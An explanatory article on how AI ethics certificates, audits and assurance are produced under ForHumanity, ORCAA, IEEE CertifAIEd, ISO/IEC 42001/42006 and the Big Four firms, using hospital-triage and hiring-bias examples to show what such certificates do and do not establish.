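# How auditors and standards bodies certify AI ethics, and what critics doubt

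## What an AI ethics certificate is and who offers one

An AI ethics certificate is a written statement by an outside body that an AI system, the organisation behind it or a person who works on it meets a set of written requirements, usually on bias, privacy, transparency and accountability. Charities, engineering associations, standards bodies and accounting firms all help produce these certificates. The schemes are new, and those with similar names cover quite different things.

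A certificate with the words "ethical AI" on it could be based on tests of the product being sold, a review of the vendor's internal policies, or an exam that one of the vendor's employees passed. A hospital manager who is shown one while choosing software to rank patients by urgency needs to know what somebody checked, against which requirements, and who would have noticed if the check was poor. She may find none of this on the certificate.

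### Audit, assurance, certification, accreditation

An audit is a structured check of evidence about a system or organisation against criteria, the written requirements it must meet to pass. The ISO definition, which the European Union Agency for Railways reproduces in *Audit*, adds that auditors must not be responsible for what they audit. *Ethics-Based Auditing to Develop Trustworthy AI* (Mökander and Floridi, 2021) applies the idea to ethics. The auditor compares an entity's behaviour with relevant principles or norms, including what it ought to do beyond what the law requires.

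Assurance is an accounting term for an outside professional's conclusion, at a stated level of confidence, about a claim someone else has made, such as directors' claims about their company's accounts or a vendor's claims about its model. According to Accounting Today's *The three ways to assess AI*, the American and Canadian accountancy bodies, AICPA and CPA Canada, expect the practitioner to gather enough evidence, weigh risk and materiality, and deliver the conclusion in a formal report. They also warned that technology consultancies and internal audit teams do work called assurance but may not follow the same professional standards.

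Certification is a third party's formal statement that a product, organisation or person meets set criteria. A certification body carries out the audit and issues the certificate. Certification bodies can themselves be accredited, which means that an organisation such as UKAS in the United Kingdom or ANAB in the United States formally recognises them as competent and impartial. The Swiss Accreditation Service's *Accreditation and certification* distinguishes accreditation, which recognises competence, from certification, which confirms compliance.

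People in the trade do not keep to these meanings. EY's *AI assessments* (2025), which the accounting firm produced with two professional bodies, found that policymakers used "audits", "assurance", "certification" and several other words interchangeably, so it used "assessments" for all of them. When PwC Canada began offering certification to the standard ISO/IEC 42001 in early 2026, its announcement, published by CanadianSME as *PwC Canada launches groundbreaking AI governance certification to build Trust in AI*, called the product "accreditation services", which literally means supervising auditors.

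The academic paper *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) reserves "audit" for a check on a system's outcomes, usually after its release. It uses "assurance" for a continuing, constructive review of both the outcomes and the process behind them, which is much more advisory than what accountants mean by the word. Because usage varies, a buyer can ask for the document and check whether it contains a pass, a professional's conclusion or a list of recommendations.

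### From the standard to the certificate

The chain is easiest to follow for ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for how an organisation manages its AI. Two international bodies, ISO and the IEC, write the standard but do not check anyone against it. ISO says that no company can be "certified by ISO" and forbids the use of its logo in connection with certification. Accreditation bodies examine the certification bodies under an international framework that the Global Accreditation Cooperation now runs in place of two older forums. The certification body audits the client. The client shows the certificate to customers and the public, who rely on checks they cannot repeat.

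For example, KPMG International, the accounting network's global organisation, obtained an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate from Schellman Compliance, a certification body accredited for that standard (KPMG, 2026). KPMG was the client here, but it also sells AI assurance to others.

A certificate looks much the same whether or not the body that issued it is accredited. Accreditation is not compulsory, and ISO cautions that a certification body without it is not necessarily disreputable. The buyer can look up a certificate in an international database, IAF CertSearch, or ask the certification body and the accreditation body directly. The database holds only accredited certificates, as ISO notes in *How to verify an accredited certification*, so a missing entry is a reason to ask questions but does not prove fraud.

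ForHumanity, a charity that writes audit rules for AI, proposes a longer chain with six roles, described in *Infrastructure of Trust for AI* (Carrier, 2021). ForHumanity writes the criteria, a government approves them, and an accreditation service appointed by the government vets the auditors. The auditor examines the client and is liable for a false statement of compliance. The sixth role is the "pre-audit service provider", a consultant who helps the client prepare but may never audit the same client, a rule that comes from the history of accounting.

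### A product, an organisation or a person

IEEE, the engineers' association, sells two certificates, both called CertifAIEd. For the product certificate, IEEE-authorised assessors evaluate an AI system against criteria on transparency, accountability, algorithmic bias and privacy. The professional certificate is for people who have trained in the IEEE framework and passed an exam, and IEEE aims it at those with at least a year's experience using AI. A vendor could therefore truthfully tell a hospital manager that its staff are IEEE-certified in AI ethics even if no assessor has evaluated its software.

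An organisation can be certified to ISO/IEC 42001, which covers its AI management system, meaning the policies, roles and processes by which it governs its AI, rather than the software itself. A vendor can have orderly procedures and still ship a model that misjudges some group of patients. Yet *PwC Canada launches new AI governance certification solution* (Consulting.ca, 2026) quotes the firm's AI trust leader presenting its new certification as a way for organisations to "prove their AI is trustworthy". The certificate supports the narrower claim that the organisation governs its AI in the way the standard requires.

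EY describes three types of assessment. Governance assessments look at whether an organization has suitable policies, processes and staff. Conformity assessments test compliance with a law or standard. Performance assessments measure the AI system's core functions, such as accuracy or freedom from discrimination. EY treats an audit against ISO/IEC 42001 as a mixture of governance and conformity, but the hospital manager mostly wants to know about performance.

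A company can hold more than one kind of certificate. KPMG International has an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, and its member firm KPMG LLP has announced another for a particular AI capability under AIUC-1, a standard for the security, safety and reliability of AI agents. An audit for one certificate does not cover the other.

### Who does the auditing

Audits are usually classified by the auditor's relation to the organisation. In ISO's *Guidelines for auditing management systems* (2026), a first-party audit is internal, while a second-party audit is done by a customer or another outside party with an interest in the organisation. Third-party audits include certification audits, accreditation assessments and audits required by a law or regulator. A review of the triage software by the vendor's own ethics team is a first-party audit, and a review by the hospital's data scientists is a second-party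 audit. Neither leads to certification, which by definition requires a third party.

An internal audit can still be useful. Kim and colleagues observe that outsiders may lack access to important data, though insiders may have conflicts of interest. The meaning of "third party" also varies. Kim and colleagues apply it to anyone outside the team that designs, develops and deploys the system, so a colleague from another department might qualify. Under ISO's scheme, that colleague is still a first-party auditor. A buyer who reads "third-party review" should therefore find out who employs the reviewer.

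In 2021 Mökander and Floridi listed a lack of clarity about "who audits whom" among the constraints on the field, and this is still unclear. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) counted more than 524 companies in the British AI assurance market in 2024, with third-party firms a relatively small part of it. AI developers themselves supply most of the assurance, according to government research that Kissin (2025) cited in *Big Four firms race to develop audits for AI products*.

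### The main practitioners

Five names come up most often, and the people behind them disagree about whether anyone can certify ethics by checklist at all.

The charity ForHumanity was founded in 2016, according to its *IAAIS Audit Manual v1.5* (2023). Its founder, Ryan Carrier, told the podcast Pondering AI that the idea of auditing AI came from his 25 years in finance, the last eight running a hedge fund. Volunteers draft its audit criteria in public, and the charity licenses them to auditors and charges individuals for certification exams. Its central claim, in ForHumanity's *Independent Audit of AI systems*, is that "binary (compliant/non-compliant)" criteria, independent auditors and regular mandatory audits can together give the public grounds for trust.

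ORCAA is the consultancy of Cathy O'Neil, the mathematician who wrote *Weapons of Math Destruction* (2016), a book about the harm algorithms do. It sells advice, statistical tests for bias, and audits of particular uses of an algorithm. The client gets a report, not a certificate. ORCAA holds that no universal auditing checklist can exist because context matters too much.

IEEE CertifAIEd grew out of an ethics certification programme that IEEE began in 2018. Through CertifAIEd, IEEE sells certificates for products and professionals, as well as training for assessors. Its clients include the City of Vienna. IEEE claims that independent assessors can evaluate an AI product against ethical criteria and that customers can learn something useful from its mark.

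In December 2023, ISO and the IEC published ISO/IEC 42001, the first international standard for AI management systems. Separate certification bodies sell the audits. The premise is that auditors can check how an organisation governs its AI much as they already check how it manages quality.

The Big Four accounting firms are Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC. PwC (2025) launched Assurance for AI in the United States in June 2025, and PwC UK (2025) followed in July with formal assurance over the controls around AI systems, a service it keeps separate from its advisory work. The firms argue that the skills and reputation they built in financial audit carry over to AI. EY has been the most candid about the difficulty. Its UK technology risk leader, Pragasen Morgan, told Kissin in June 2025 that the firms were "still quite a way away" from unequivocal assurance of an AI model. When EY (2026) announced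 its own AI assurance services in April 2026, it described the complexities of such work as "dynamic and still emerging".

The sharpest disagreement is between ForHumanity and O'Neil's firm, ORCAA, though it is narrower than the slogans suggest. ORCAA accepts that an audit for one specific purpose may be repeatable, and it sells the annual bias audits that New York City requires for automated hiring tools. ForHumanity adapts its criteria to each jurisdiction and adds requirements for each AI system. They still disagree about the role of judgement. ForHumanity wants each criterion to have a plain yes or no answer, while ORCAA insists that "human discussion and judgment will always be essential". A certificate requires a yes or no, which partly explains why ORCAA delivers reports instead.

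### The model they borrow

Most of these schemes are modelled on the audit of company accounts, and ForHumanity says so openly. According to Carrier, the American accounting industry set up the Financial Accounting Standards Board in 1973 to settle common rules, the Generally Accepted Accounting Principles, and the securities regulator eventually required listed companies to follow them. A company prepares its accounts, an auditor who did not write the rules checks the accounts against them, and investors rely on the auditor's conclusion instead of inspecting the books themselves. Carrier wants AI audits to divide the work in the same way.

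The obvious objection is Enron, the American energy company that collapsed in 2001 after inflating its earnings with the help of its auditor, Arthur Andersen. ForHumanity's *Auditing AI and Autonomous systems* replies that auditors examine thousands of companies every year without fanfare, and that Enron was "an outlier of the most extreme kind". The cause was a conflict of interest. In 2000 Andersen earned $25 million from Enron for auditing and $27 million for consulting, so it was often checking the results of its own advice. Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. ForHumanity's licences include its own interpretation of the act's independence rules. Under them, anyone who helps a client prepare for an audit cannot audit that client, and auditors must use rules written by someone else. ForHumanity admits that determined fraud will always beat a transparent system, because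 published rules also show cheats what to get around.

This is persuasive as an account of what went wrong at Enron and how to guard against it, but less so as evidence that auditing mostly works. ForHumanity sets Enron against "the 99.99% of regular audits" without giving a source for the figure, and an uneventful audit may mean that the accounts were honest or that nobody caught the problem. ForHumanity also says that investors and analysts exposed the fraud by reading the disclosures that Enron had to publish, which weakens the case for auditing. The hospital manager will seldom have anything comparable to read about a piece of software. The UK government reported that even auditors may not get the information they need, because the firms under audit may be unwilling to hand it over.

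The bigger problem with the analogy is that accounting has agreed rules and licensed auditors, while AI ethics so far has neither in comparable form. Kissin found that some "assurance" on sale was only light-touch advice or a check against a single law. CAalley's *New UK AI audit standard aims to crack down on ‘wild west’* (2025) reported a July 2025 warning from the British Standards Institution that "hundreds" of "unchecked" groups were offering AI audits, many of which also develop AI. In September 2025, the UK government concluded that technical standards for AI systems and their assurance were still developing. It also found that no existing certificate of competence in AI assurance came from a UKAS-accredited organisation.

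That may improve with time. Other differences look harder to overcome, and Carrier concedes several of them. Accountants master one narrow field in depth, but an AI audit draws on law, ethics and cybersecurity, so teams of specialists will have to do the work. Much of what an auditor learned in the 1970s would still be useful today, while Carrier compares the pace of change in AI to rewriting the entire tax code every few years. Morgan, at EY, worried that the models themselves develop over time and do not always react the same way to the same situation. A financial audit covers a period that has ended, but the hospital manager wants to know how the software will behave next year, after several updates.

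She therefore cannot assume that a certificate for AI deserves the trust she gives audited accounts. She has to ask whether the criteria are definite enough for an auditor to check, what the audit examined, and why she should trust the auditor.

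## Turning ethical values into criteria an auditor can check

An auditor cannot check whether software is fair until someone has written down what counts as evidence of fairness. ForHumanity breaks values like this into a great many yes-or-no requirements. IEEE selects requirements to suit each product, while ORCAA starts from the people an algorithm could harm and designs tests around their concerns. All three methods require ethical judgement, but different people make it at different stages.

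### ForHumanity's yes-or-no criteria

Carrier, Potkewitz and colleagues (2021), in *Comments of ForHumanity In the Matter of Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework*, told the American standards agency NIST that the charity sorts AI risks into ethics, bias, privacy, trust and cybersecurity. It then breaks each category into thousands of binary requirements. The charity had roughly 500 volunteers to draft them then and more than 3,200 by July 2026, according to ForHumanity's *Guidance on Supporting AAA System Procurement v1.0* (2026). ("AAA" stands for AI, algorithmic and autonomous.)

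ForHumanity rejects ambiguous criteria because, it argues, an auditor who meets one becomes risk-averse and presumes that the client has failed. The auditor also cannot certify anyone as partly compliant. But an auditor who wants to keep a client might just as easily read a vague criterion generously, which seems an even better reason for clear wording.

Each criterion contains one of three verbs. "Shall" marks a requirement. With "should", the client can either comply or document that it has accepted the risk, and why. With "may", it records its choice and the pros and cons. A client could therefore decline every "should" and still pass if it wrote down its reasons.

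The 2026 guidance is for organisations that buy AI. Its criteria have the form an auditor would use, although it is not itself a certification scheme. One requires top management to "appoint a natural person(s) trained in Algorithm Ethics" to the team that specifies the system, and to make that person accountable for applying the organisation's code of ethics. The auditor looks for correspondence that proves the appointment, which makes this almost a yes-or-no check.

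Another criterion is harder to interpret. Under it, the same team "shall establish metrics, measurements, and thresholds" for judging whether the vendor's bias assessments are sufficient. These include its assessment of adverse impact, which occurs when the system selects some group much less often than others. The criterion is binary, and an auditor can confirm from the procedure manual that a threshold exists. But the criterion does not set the threshold for adverse impact. The organisation's own ethics committee makes that ethical decision, and ForHumanity offers 70%, 80% and 90% as examples.

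Some criteria have more ethical content. The ethics committee has to check whether a proposed system would exploit vulnerable people, or detect emotions at work or in education without validation and a way to appeal. It also has to check that the system has a validated causal hypothesis. For the hospital manager's triage software, that would mean asking the vendor why its inputs should predict urgency, not only whether they did in old data.

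### What counts as evidence

ForHumanity's *Audit Manual for Independent Audit of AI Systems v1.5* (2023) lists six kinds of evidence: contracts, correspondence, internal logs, procedure manuals, public disclosures and "physical testing". Physical testing can mean studying records of past events, watching a process or running a technical test. High-level policies are not enough to show that a procedure has been put into practice. An auditor may replace the listed kind of evidence with one that gives more assurance, but not with one that gives less.

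For an ethical decision, the auditor expects minutes of the debate, documents that weigh the trade-offs, and a record of the conclusion and the remaining risk. The auditor also needs a trail showing that somebody carried the decision out. ForHumanity does not prescribe the decision itself. An auditor could learn a lot from such a file about how the triage vendor reached its decisions, but little about how often the software misjudges a patient.

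The auditor still needs judgement. Certification bodies decide "in their sole discretion" whether a client complies, and ForHumanity gives them templates and guidance for deciding when evidence is sufficient. Binary criteria leave less room for disagreement, but two competent auditors could still read the same meeting minutes and disagree about whether a real debate took place.

ForHumanity leaves another part of the ethics to local law. For instance, socioeconomic status is a protected characteristic in Scotland but not in American law, so the criteria on bias differ. The charity supports gender equality, but it will draft criteria without it for a country that does not hold that principle. It argues that elected officials should settle such questions. That is a reasonable position for an unelected charity, but it means that "compliant" can describe quite different conduct in two countries.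 If a country's law is unjust, people may not be able to tell from the certificate.

ForHumanity's *Projects* lists the schemes. The foundational scheme is CORE, which covers general governance and has versions for companies that provide AI systems and companies that deploy them. Others cover the EU AI Act, cybersecurity, disability access, children's safety online, ethics committees, and privacy law in places from California to Bermuda. The list shows which criteria exist, but not how many clients have passed an audit against them.

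Hiring has its own scheme. ForHumanity's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT) Use Case Definitions* (2026), a January draft for the European Union, divides the tools into 14 categories, from job seeking to dismissal. A client must obtain assurance under CORE or the EU AI Act scheme at the same time. The client has to meet only the criteria for the uses named in its audit contract, so a vendor could hold a certificate for its recruitment software even if no auditor had examined its workplace surveillance software. ForHumanity forbids clients to define the scope misleadingly, but a buyer should still read the scope first.

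### IEEE's drivers and inhibitors

IEEE says on its product page that there is "no generally accepted test or standard approach" for AI ethics. Its own approach, CertifAIEd, has separate criteria for each of its four areas, which include transparency and privacy. IEEE writes these criteria by considering what would help a quality emerge in a system, which it calls a driver, and what would hinder it, which it calls an inhibitor. IEEE (2022) applies this analysis to preventing harmful bias, and a companion specification applies it to accountability.

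For the triage software, a driver of accountability might be a named doctor with the authority to switch it off. An inhibitor might be a contract under which the hospital and the vendor can each blame the other for a mistake. An assessor can look for both. Checking for inhibitors is useful because a company describing its own good practices is unlikely to mention them.

A product goes through four phases on its way to the mark:

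1. In the enquiry, the client and IEEE's experts agree on the product's ethical scope, complexity and impact.
2. In ethics profiling, they determine how much ethical risk it poses and which criteria apply.
3. In the assessment, the experts compare the product with those criteria and the evidence required. The client then writes what IEEE calls a "Case for Ethics", a document explaining how the product conforms.
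4. In certification, an authorised certifier reviews that document independently, writes a report, issues the certificate and mark, and adds the product to a registry.

The profiling probably matters most to a buyer, since nobody tests a product against criteria left out at that stage. Two products with the same mark may therefore have faced different requirements. This tailoring partly addresses ORCAA's point about context, but it makes the mark harder to interpret without the profile.

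On its European site, IEEE describes the certificate as an assessment of "ethics governance" during design and implementation, which makes it less of a product test than the name suggests. The hospital manager can't conclude from the mark that an assessor measured error rates in a working hospital.

Vienna was the first city to earn the mark, and it is still the example on that European page. IEEE recommends an account of the case by Dietmar Schabus, a data scientist at Wiener Stadtwerke, the city's own utilities group. Because he works for the client, he is well placed to explain the process but less so to judge whether residents benefit from it. IEEE's product page links to a registry where buyers can look up a particular certified product, but the page gives no total, so IEEE's publicity doesn't show how common the mark is.

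In 2026 IEEE also offers a lighter product with a confusingly similar name. Individual assessors who have passed IEEE's courses can pay $999 a year for a licence to carry out a basic review and use the logo "assessed with IEEE CertifAIEd". The company whose product they review pays $499 a year for a place in a separate registry, and can later upgrade to full certification for $2,999. IEEE states that these assessments do not meet the requirements for certification, but a customer who sees the logo may not notice the difference between "assessed" and "certified".

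### ORCAA's Ethical Matrix

ORCAA starts with a grid rather than with criteria. It adapted this grid, called the Ethical Matrix, from bioethics. Each row is a group of stakeholders and each column is a concern. For the triage software, the rows might include patients, nurses, the hospital and the vendor, and the columns might include wrong rankings, unequal treatment, privacy and cost. For each cell, the team asks how the concern would affect the group. For example, a patient whom the software wrongly ranks as non-urgent could die, and a nurse who receives too many false alarms may start to ignore them.

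The team then decides which cells matter most and turns those into tests. If the worst danger is that the software wrongly ranks some groups of patients too low more often than others, the auditor can take everyone who later needed emergency care and compare how often the software had ranked men and women, or older and younger patients, as non-urgent. The team also gives the hospital its reason for choosing each test, so the hospital can dispute it.

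This is why O'Neil argues against a universal checklist. If the hospital used the same model to plan how many nurses to put on a shift, a wrong ranking for one patient would matter much less, and a wrong total would matter more. The code would be the same, but the stakeholders and their worst fears would be different. An auditor using a checklist written for one use could end up measuring errors that are harmless in the other.

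However, the matrix's results depend on who fills it in, and a team that forgets a group of stakeholders will not test for harm to them. Two teams could also produce different tests for competing products, making it hard for a buyer to compare them. Written criteria make comparison easier, and they can require a team to consider groups it might otherwise forget, such as disabled patients.

### A hiring example

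Bias looks like the easiest ethical concern to turn into a number. Suppose a company uses software to shortlist applicants for warehouse jobs, and it selects 80 of 200 men (40%) and 28 of 100 women (28%). The impact ratio is the lower selection rate divided by the higher one, or 28% ÷ 40% = 0.70.

The four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb in American federal guidelines from 1978, generally treats a ratio below 0.80 as evidence of adverse impact. The software selected 28 women and would have had to select 32 to reach 0.80.

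Companies use the same ratio in public. pymetrics, a hiring-assessment firm, tells applicants that a ratio below 0.8 indicates potential bias, one between 0.8 and 0.9 is acceptable but needs monitoring, and a higher one means "No Evidence of Bias". The last label is too broad, because a ratio close to 1 for men and women doesn't show whether the test measures anything relevant to the job, or how it treats a disabled applicant.

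ORCAA goes further with a method called Explainable Fairness. The auditor measures the gap between groups, asks which factors may legitimately explain it, and then measures the gap that remains after accounting for them. In the warehouse example, the company points out that some applicants have a forklift licence, so the auditor splits the figures by whether applicants have one.

| Applicants | Men selected | Women selected | Impact ratio |
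|---|---|---|---|
| With a licence | 60 of 120 (50%) | 6 of 12 (50%) | 1.00 |
| Without a licence | 20 of 80 (25%) | 22 of 88 (25%) | 1.00 |
| All | 80 of 200 (40%) | 28 of 100 (28%) | 0.70 |

The gap between men and women disappears among people with licences and among people without them. The software favours people with licences, and 60% of the men have one, compared with 12% of the women. These figures contain no other difference between men and women.

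That clears the software only if the licence is a fair requirement. If new staff drive forklifts from their first morning, it probably is. If the company trains every recruit anyway, requiring a licence does little except keep women out. A job where one worker in five ever drives falls somewhere in between. Under American discrimination law, an employer may have to show that a requirement with unequal effects is related to the job, but somebody still has to decide how strong the relation must be. Statistics can show how much the licence requirement contributes to the result, but not whether the requirement is fair.

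A pass-or-fail result can hide this decision. The same software, tested on the same applicants, fails under the four-fifths rule with the overall figures but passes if the auditor accepts the licence as a legitimate factor. It would also avoid a finding of adverse impact if an ethics committee using ForHumanity's definition had set the threshold at 70%, because its ratio of 0.70 would not be below the threshold.

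The adjusted figures are also sensitive to small changes. Only 12 women have licences, and if the software had selected four of them instead of six, the ratio among licence holders would have dropped to 0.67. Readers cannot see this if an auditor reports the ratio without the numbers used to calculate it.

DCWP, the city agency that enforces New York City's law on bias audits, explains that the law does not require any specific action on the results, even when they are unfavourable. Other laws against discrimination still apply.

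### Can anyone certify ethics?

Auditors can express bias as a ratio, but not dignity or solidarity, so they may check only what they can measure and call the result ethics. *The emergence of artificial intelligence ethics auditing* (2024), by Daniel Schiff, Stephanie Kelley and Javier Camacho Ibáñez, reports signs of this. In 2022 they interviewed 34 people from 23 organisations in seven countries. The audits their interviewees described centred on bias, privacy and explainability, and neglected other principles. These audits also tended to neglect stakeholders, who are the starting point of ORCAA's method.

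Interviews from 2022 are weak evidence about practice in late 2026, and the written criteria have become broader. ForHumanity's July guidance calls for experts with a duty of care to vulnerable groups and for feedback from a diverse range of stakeholders. It also suggests asking vendors about emissions and water use, and whether something other than AI would solve the problem better. An auditor who followed it would have to look beyond bias, privacy and explainability. But the guidance shows only what its drafters want auditors to check, and we would need a study of recent audit reports to know whether auditors do so.

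Most of the added breadth also comes from requirements about process. An auditor can verify that a vendor consulted disabled patients, but would find it much harder to verify that the vendor listened, and no criterion can guarantee that the product treats those patients well. "Certified ethical" is therefore an overstatement under any of these schemes. An auditor could reasonably support a claim such as "the vendor identified these groups, consulted them and set this limit on unequal errors."

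Practitioners reply, reasonably, that explicit criteria can at least be contested and revised. A company that only promises to be fair gives its critics nothing specific to challenge. Anyone may join ForHumanity and comment on its draft criteria word by word, and the charity records the comments publicly. Once a scheme is in use, auditors and their clients can appeal to the charity's executive team to amend or suspend a criterion. The result of a successful appeal lasts for a year unless the charity extends it.

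ForHumanity opens its appeals procedure to certification bodies and the organisations they audit, but mentions no equivalent for a patient or a rejected job applicant. The considerations in deciding an appeal include the best interest of humanity and how far the certification body can minimise its own risk, which will sometimes conflict. Outsiders can comment on drafts, but a job applicant is unlikely to have heard of ForHumanity before the software rejects her.

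The reply also works better for the published criteria than for the choices a client makes under them. Anyone can criticise a rule that tells an ethics committee to set a threshold, but the company may keep the threshold itself private. ForHumanity's definition of an ethical risk assessment, the document in which the committee studies its ethical choices, addresses this by requiring the organisation to share the assessment publicly. The hospital manager can ask the triage vendor for that document, or its equivalent under another scheme, and see which errors the vendor decided to tolerate, for which patients, and who agreed to it.

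## Auditing the organisation: ISO/IEC 42001 and the accounting firms

A vendor with no product certificate may offer the hospital manager an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate for its AI management system. The big accounting firms mostly sell assurance reports rather than certificates. Either document can be useful to her, but she may not learn from it how often the triage software misjudges patients.

### What the company has to do

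Under ISO/IEC 42001, a company first decides which of its AI activities the management system will cover and whether it produces, provides or uses AI systems. Its top management adopts an AI policy, sets objectives and makes people responsible for them. The company then assesses the risks of its AI and the possible effects on people and society. Tamura (2025), in *What to Expect in the ISO 42001 Certification Process*, recommends assessing the effects first, because the findings help the company manage risk. Tamura works for Schellman, the certification body that audited KPMG International. For the triage vendor, the impact assessment would cover what happens to a patient whom the software ranks too low. The risk assessment would cover how likely such an error is, and the vendor would then choose measures to prevent it.

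An annex to the standard lists 38 such measures, called controls, under nine objectives, according to Sigman (2025) in *ISO 42001*, another guide by a Schellman auditor. The controls cover areas such as policies, impact assessments, data and the life cycle of an AI system. The company writes a statement of applicability, which lists the controls that apply to it and gives reasons for omitting any others. For example, a hospital that buys all its software from vendors might omit the controls on developing AI.

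The standard gives the company a lot of freedom. One control requires the company to define how it will test its AI systems and by what criteria, but the standard sets no acceptable error rate. As with ForHumanity's threshold for bias, the company makes the ethical decision and the auditor checks that the company made it properly.

The company also proposes the scope. AIQI Consortium's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ) about ISO/IEC 42001*, from an industry group, explains that a single department can count as the "organisation". A new company may qualify before it is fully operational if it can show its procedures are in place. The certification body has to make sure the scope includes all significant processes and risks relevant to the AI system. That should stop a vendor from certifying how it develops the triage software while leaving out how it tests it, though the vendor could probably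 still certify only the department that makes its appointment-booking chatbot.

### From documents to certificate

ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, sets rules for certification bodies and supplements an older standard for management-system audits (ISO, 2025). NABCB's *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report* (2026), a checklist from an Indian accreditation body, presents both standards together.

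In stage 1 the auditors mainly read documents: the scope, the policies, the methods for assessing risk and impact, and the statement of applicability. They also talk to senior managers. This usually takes one or two days. The auditors then report any problems that could become failures later. By Tamura's account, the client normally has four to 12 weeks to fix them. If more than six months pass, the auditors may have to repeat stage 1.

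In stage 2 the auditors look at practice. One aim, according to the rulebook, is to confirm that the client "adheres to its own policies, objectives and procedures". Suppose the triage vendor's policy requires a doctor to approve every update. The auditor could pick ten updates, ask for the approvals, compare their dates with the release log and interview one of the doctors. If two updates went out without approval, the auditor records a nonconformity, which is a failure to meet a specific requirement.

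The auditor also has to decide how serious a nonconformity is. LRQA, a certification body, tells its clients in *ISO/IEC 42001:2023 Audit process* that a major nonconformity is one that raises significant doubt about whether the system can achieve what it is meant to. A minor one is a weakness that has not yet had a significant effect. The certification body must verify that the client has corrected a major nonconformity before it issues a certificate, but it need only accept the client's plan for correcting a minor one. Two missing approvals might be either, depending on why they were missing and what the updates changed. Someone who did not carry out the audit then decides whether to certify the client.

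The certificate lasts for three years. The auditors return at least once a calendar year for a surveillance audit, which takes about a third as long as the first audit and covers only part of the system. LRQA normally visits every six months. The auditors carry out a fuller audit before the certificate expires.

That schedule is slow for software that may change every month. For high-risk or sensitive uses such as health, ISO/IEC 42006 partly addresses this by requiring the certification body and the client to agree on what the client will monitor between visits. For triage software, one sensible measurement would be the share of emergencies it misses. A change in the agreed measurements can lead to an extra check. The certification body can also audit at short notice to investigate a complaint, such as a hospital's report that the vendor is ignoring its own procedures.

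### What an auditor can examine in seven days

ISO/IEC 42006 includes a table of minimum audit times. The starting point is the number of people who work on AI under the client's control, with part-timers counted by their hours. Sensiba, an American accounting firm, reproduces the table for smaller clients. These are some of its figures, in auditor days:

| People working on AI | AI producer | AI user | Several roles |
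|---|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | 5 | 3.5 | 6.5 |
| 16–25 | 7 | 4.5 | 9.5 |
| 126–175 | 13 | 9 | 17.5 |

If the triage vendor has 20 people producing AI, its first audit takes at least seven auditor days, equivalent to two auditors working for three and a half days. The minimum rises to 9.5 auditor days if the vendor has several roles, for instance because it also uses AI itself. A vendor with 150 people producing AI needs 13 auditor days.

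JSA's *JIS Q 42006*, a Japanese translation of the rulebook, defines a day as eight hours. The total covers the whole initial audit, including planning and the report, but not travel. At least 70% of it should normally go on the audit itself, in person or remotely. For the vendor with 20 people, that means about 39 of the 56 hours. If all 38 controls apply, the auditors have roughly an hour for each, with no time left for the rest of the standard, such as how top management reviews the system. For a vendor with 150 people, they would have just under two hours per control.

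In an hour, a good auditor can read an impact assessment, question the person who wrote it and check that somebody approved it before the product's release. She can also compare a test report with the company's criteria. She probably won't have time to rerun the test on patient records, and she might not have them. A client may tell the certification body beforehand that source code or raw data are too sensitive to show. The body then decides whether it can audit the system adequately without them. If it can't, the audit does not go ahead until the client grants access.

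The seven days are a starting point, and the certification body must add time for complications such as high-risk uses, extra regulations and outside suppliers. In one of the rulebook's worked examples, the time for a medical-device company with only five people working on AI rises from 6.5 days to 10.3, largely because the company must follow three sets of regulations and has a complex system.

In a less reassuring example, a company with 10,500 employees in Australia and Spain uses a single AI system to track everyone's working hours and efficiency. The audit gets 12 days, 11 from the table and one for a second set of regulations. The system's sensitive purpose adds no time, because the basic time already allows for one, and the example treats the system as not high-risk. Yet the EU AI Act lists software that monitors and evaluates workers' performance among its high-risk uses, and part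 of this company is in Spain.

The basic audit times in ISO/IEC 42006 appear to come from information security audits, which certification bodies have long experience conducting. In Intertek's *体系认证人天表*, a certification body's list of audit times, the figures for security audits match those for AI producers at every size up to 10,700 people. Using these times was a reasonable start, but it doesn't show that seven days are enough for an AI audit.

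The auditors work from samples. LRQA warns its clients that finding no problem in an area does not mean there is none.

### What the certificate leaves out

The certificate covers an organisation's management, not its software. ISO/IEC 42006 therefore requires the certificate to state that it does not authorise the labelling of products, processes or services. A vendor that prints "ISO 42001 certified" on the box of its triage software breaks this rule.

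The audit can still cover performance indirectly, because the auditors have to determine whether the client has achieved the objectives it set for its management system. They need evidence that the triage vendor missed fewer than 2% of emergencies in every age group if that was its objective, but only training records if its objective was to train all staff in responsible AI. A vendor with modest objectives may therefore find it easier to pass. The certificate must identify the version of the statement of applicability it is based on, so the hospital manager can ask for that document, and for the objectives as well.

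Workday, whose software many employers use to handle job applications, is an example of how far a certificate can be from what matters to the public. Workday (2025) announced in June that Schellman had certified it to ISO/IEC 42001. Another firm, Coalfire, had attested that it followed the AI risk framework of the American standards agency NIST. Workday called these "accreditations" and wrote that the step "directly addresses any concerns" about how it identifies and reduces risks to human rights and safety. It said both assessments covered its "AI governance program", but the announcement does not list the products or departments in the certificate's scope.

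Workday was also defending a lawsuit, *Mobley v. Workday*. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, says he applied for more than 100 jobs with employers that used Workday and was turned down every time. He alleges that Workday's screening tools discriminate by race, age and disability, which the company denies. In May 2025, less than a month before the announcement, a federal judge in California gave preliminary permission for the age claims to go ahead on behalf of other applicants aged 40 and over. She did not rule on whether the software had discriminated against them.

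None of this suggests that Schellman did a poor audit. Its auditors had to judge whether Workday governs its AI as the standard requires, while the lawsuit concerns what happened to particular applicants. The certificate could be valid whether Workday wins or loses the case. An employer worried about age discrimination would learn more from the selection rates for applicants over and under 40, preferably at its own company.

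### Customers and the EU AI Act

Certification is voluntary, but a large customer can make it a condition of doing business. Sigman attributes some of the growth in demand to Microsoft, which requires certification from some suppliers with high-risk uses of AI. He expected demand to grow at least as much in 2025 as in 2024, but he gives no number of certificates, and his employer sells the audits. In August 2026, Japan adopted ISO/IEC 42006, which sets rules for the auditors, as a national standard, JSA's *JIS Q 42006:2026* (2026). The German standards body DIN (2026) issued a draft of a European version the same month.

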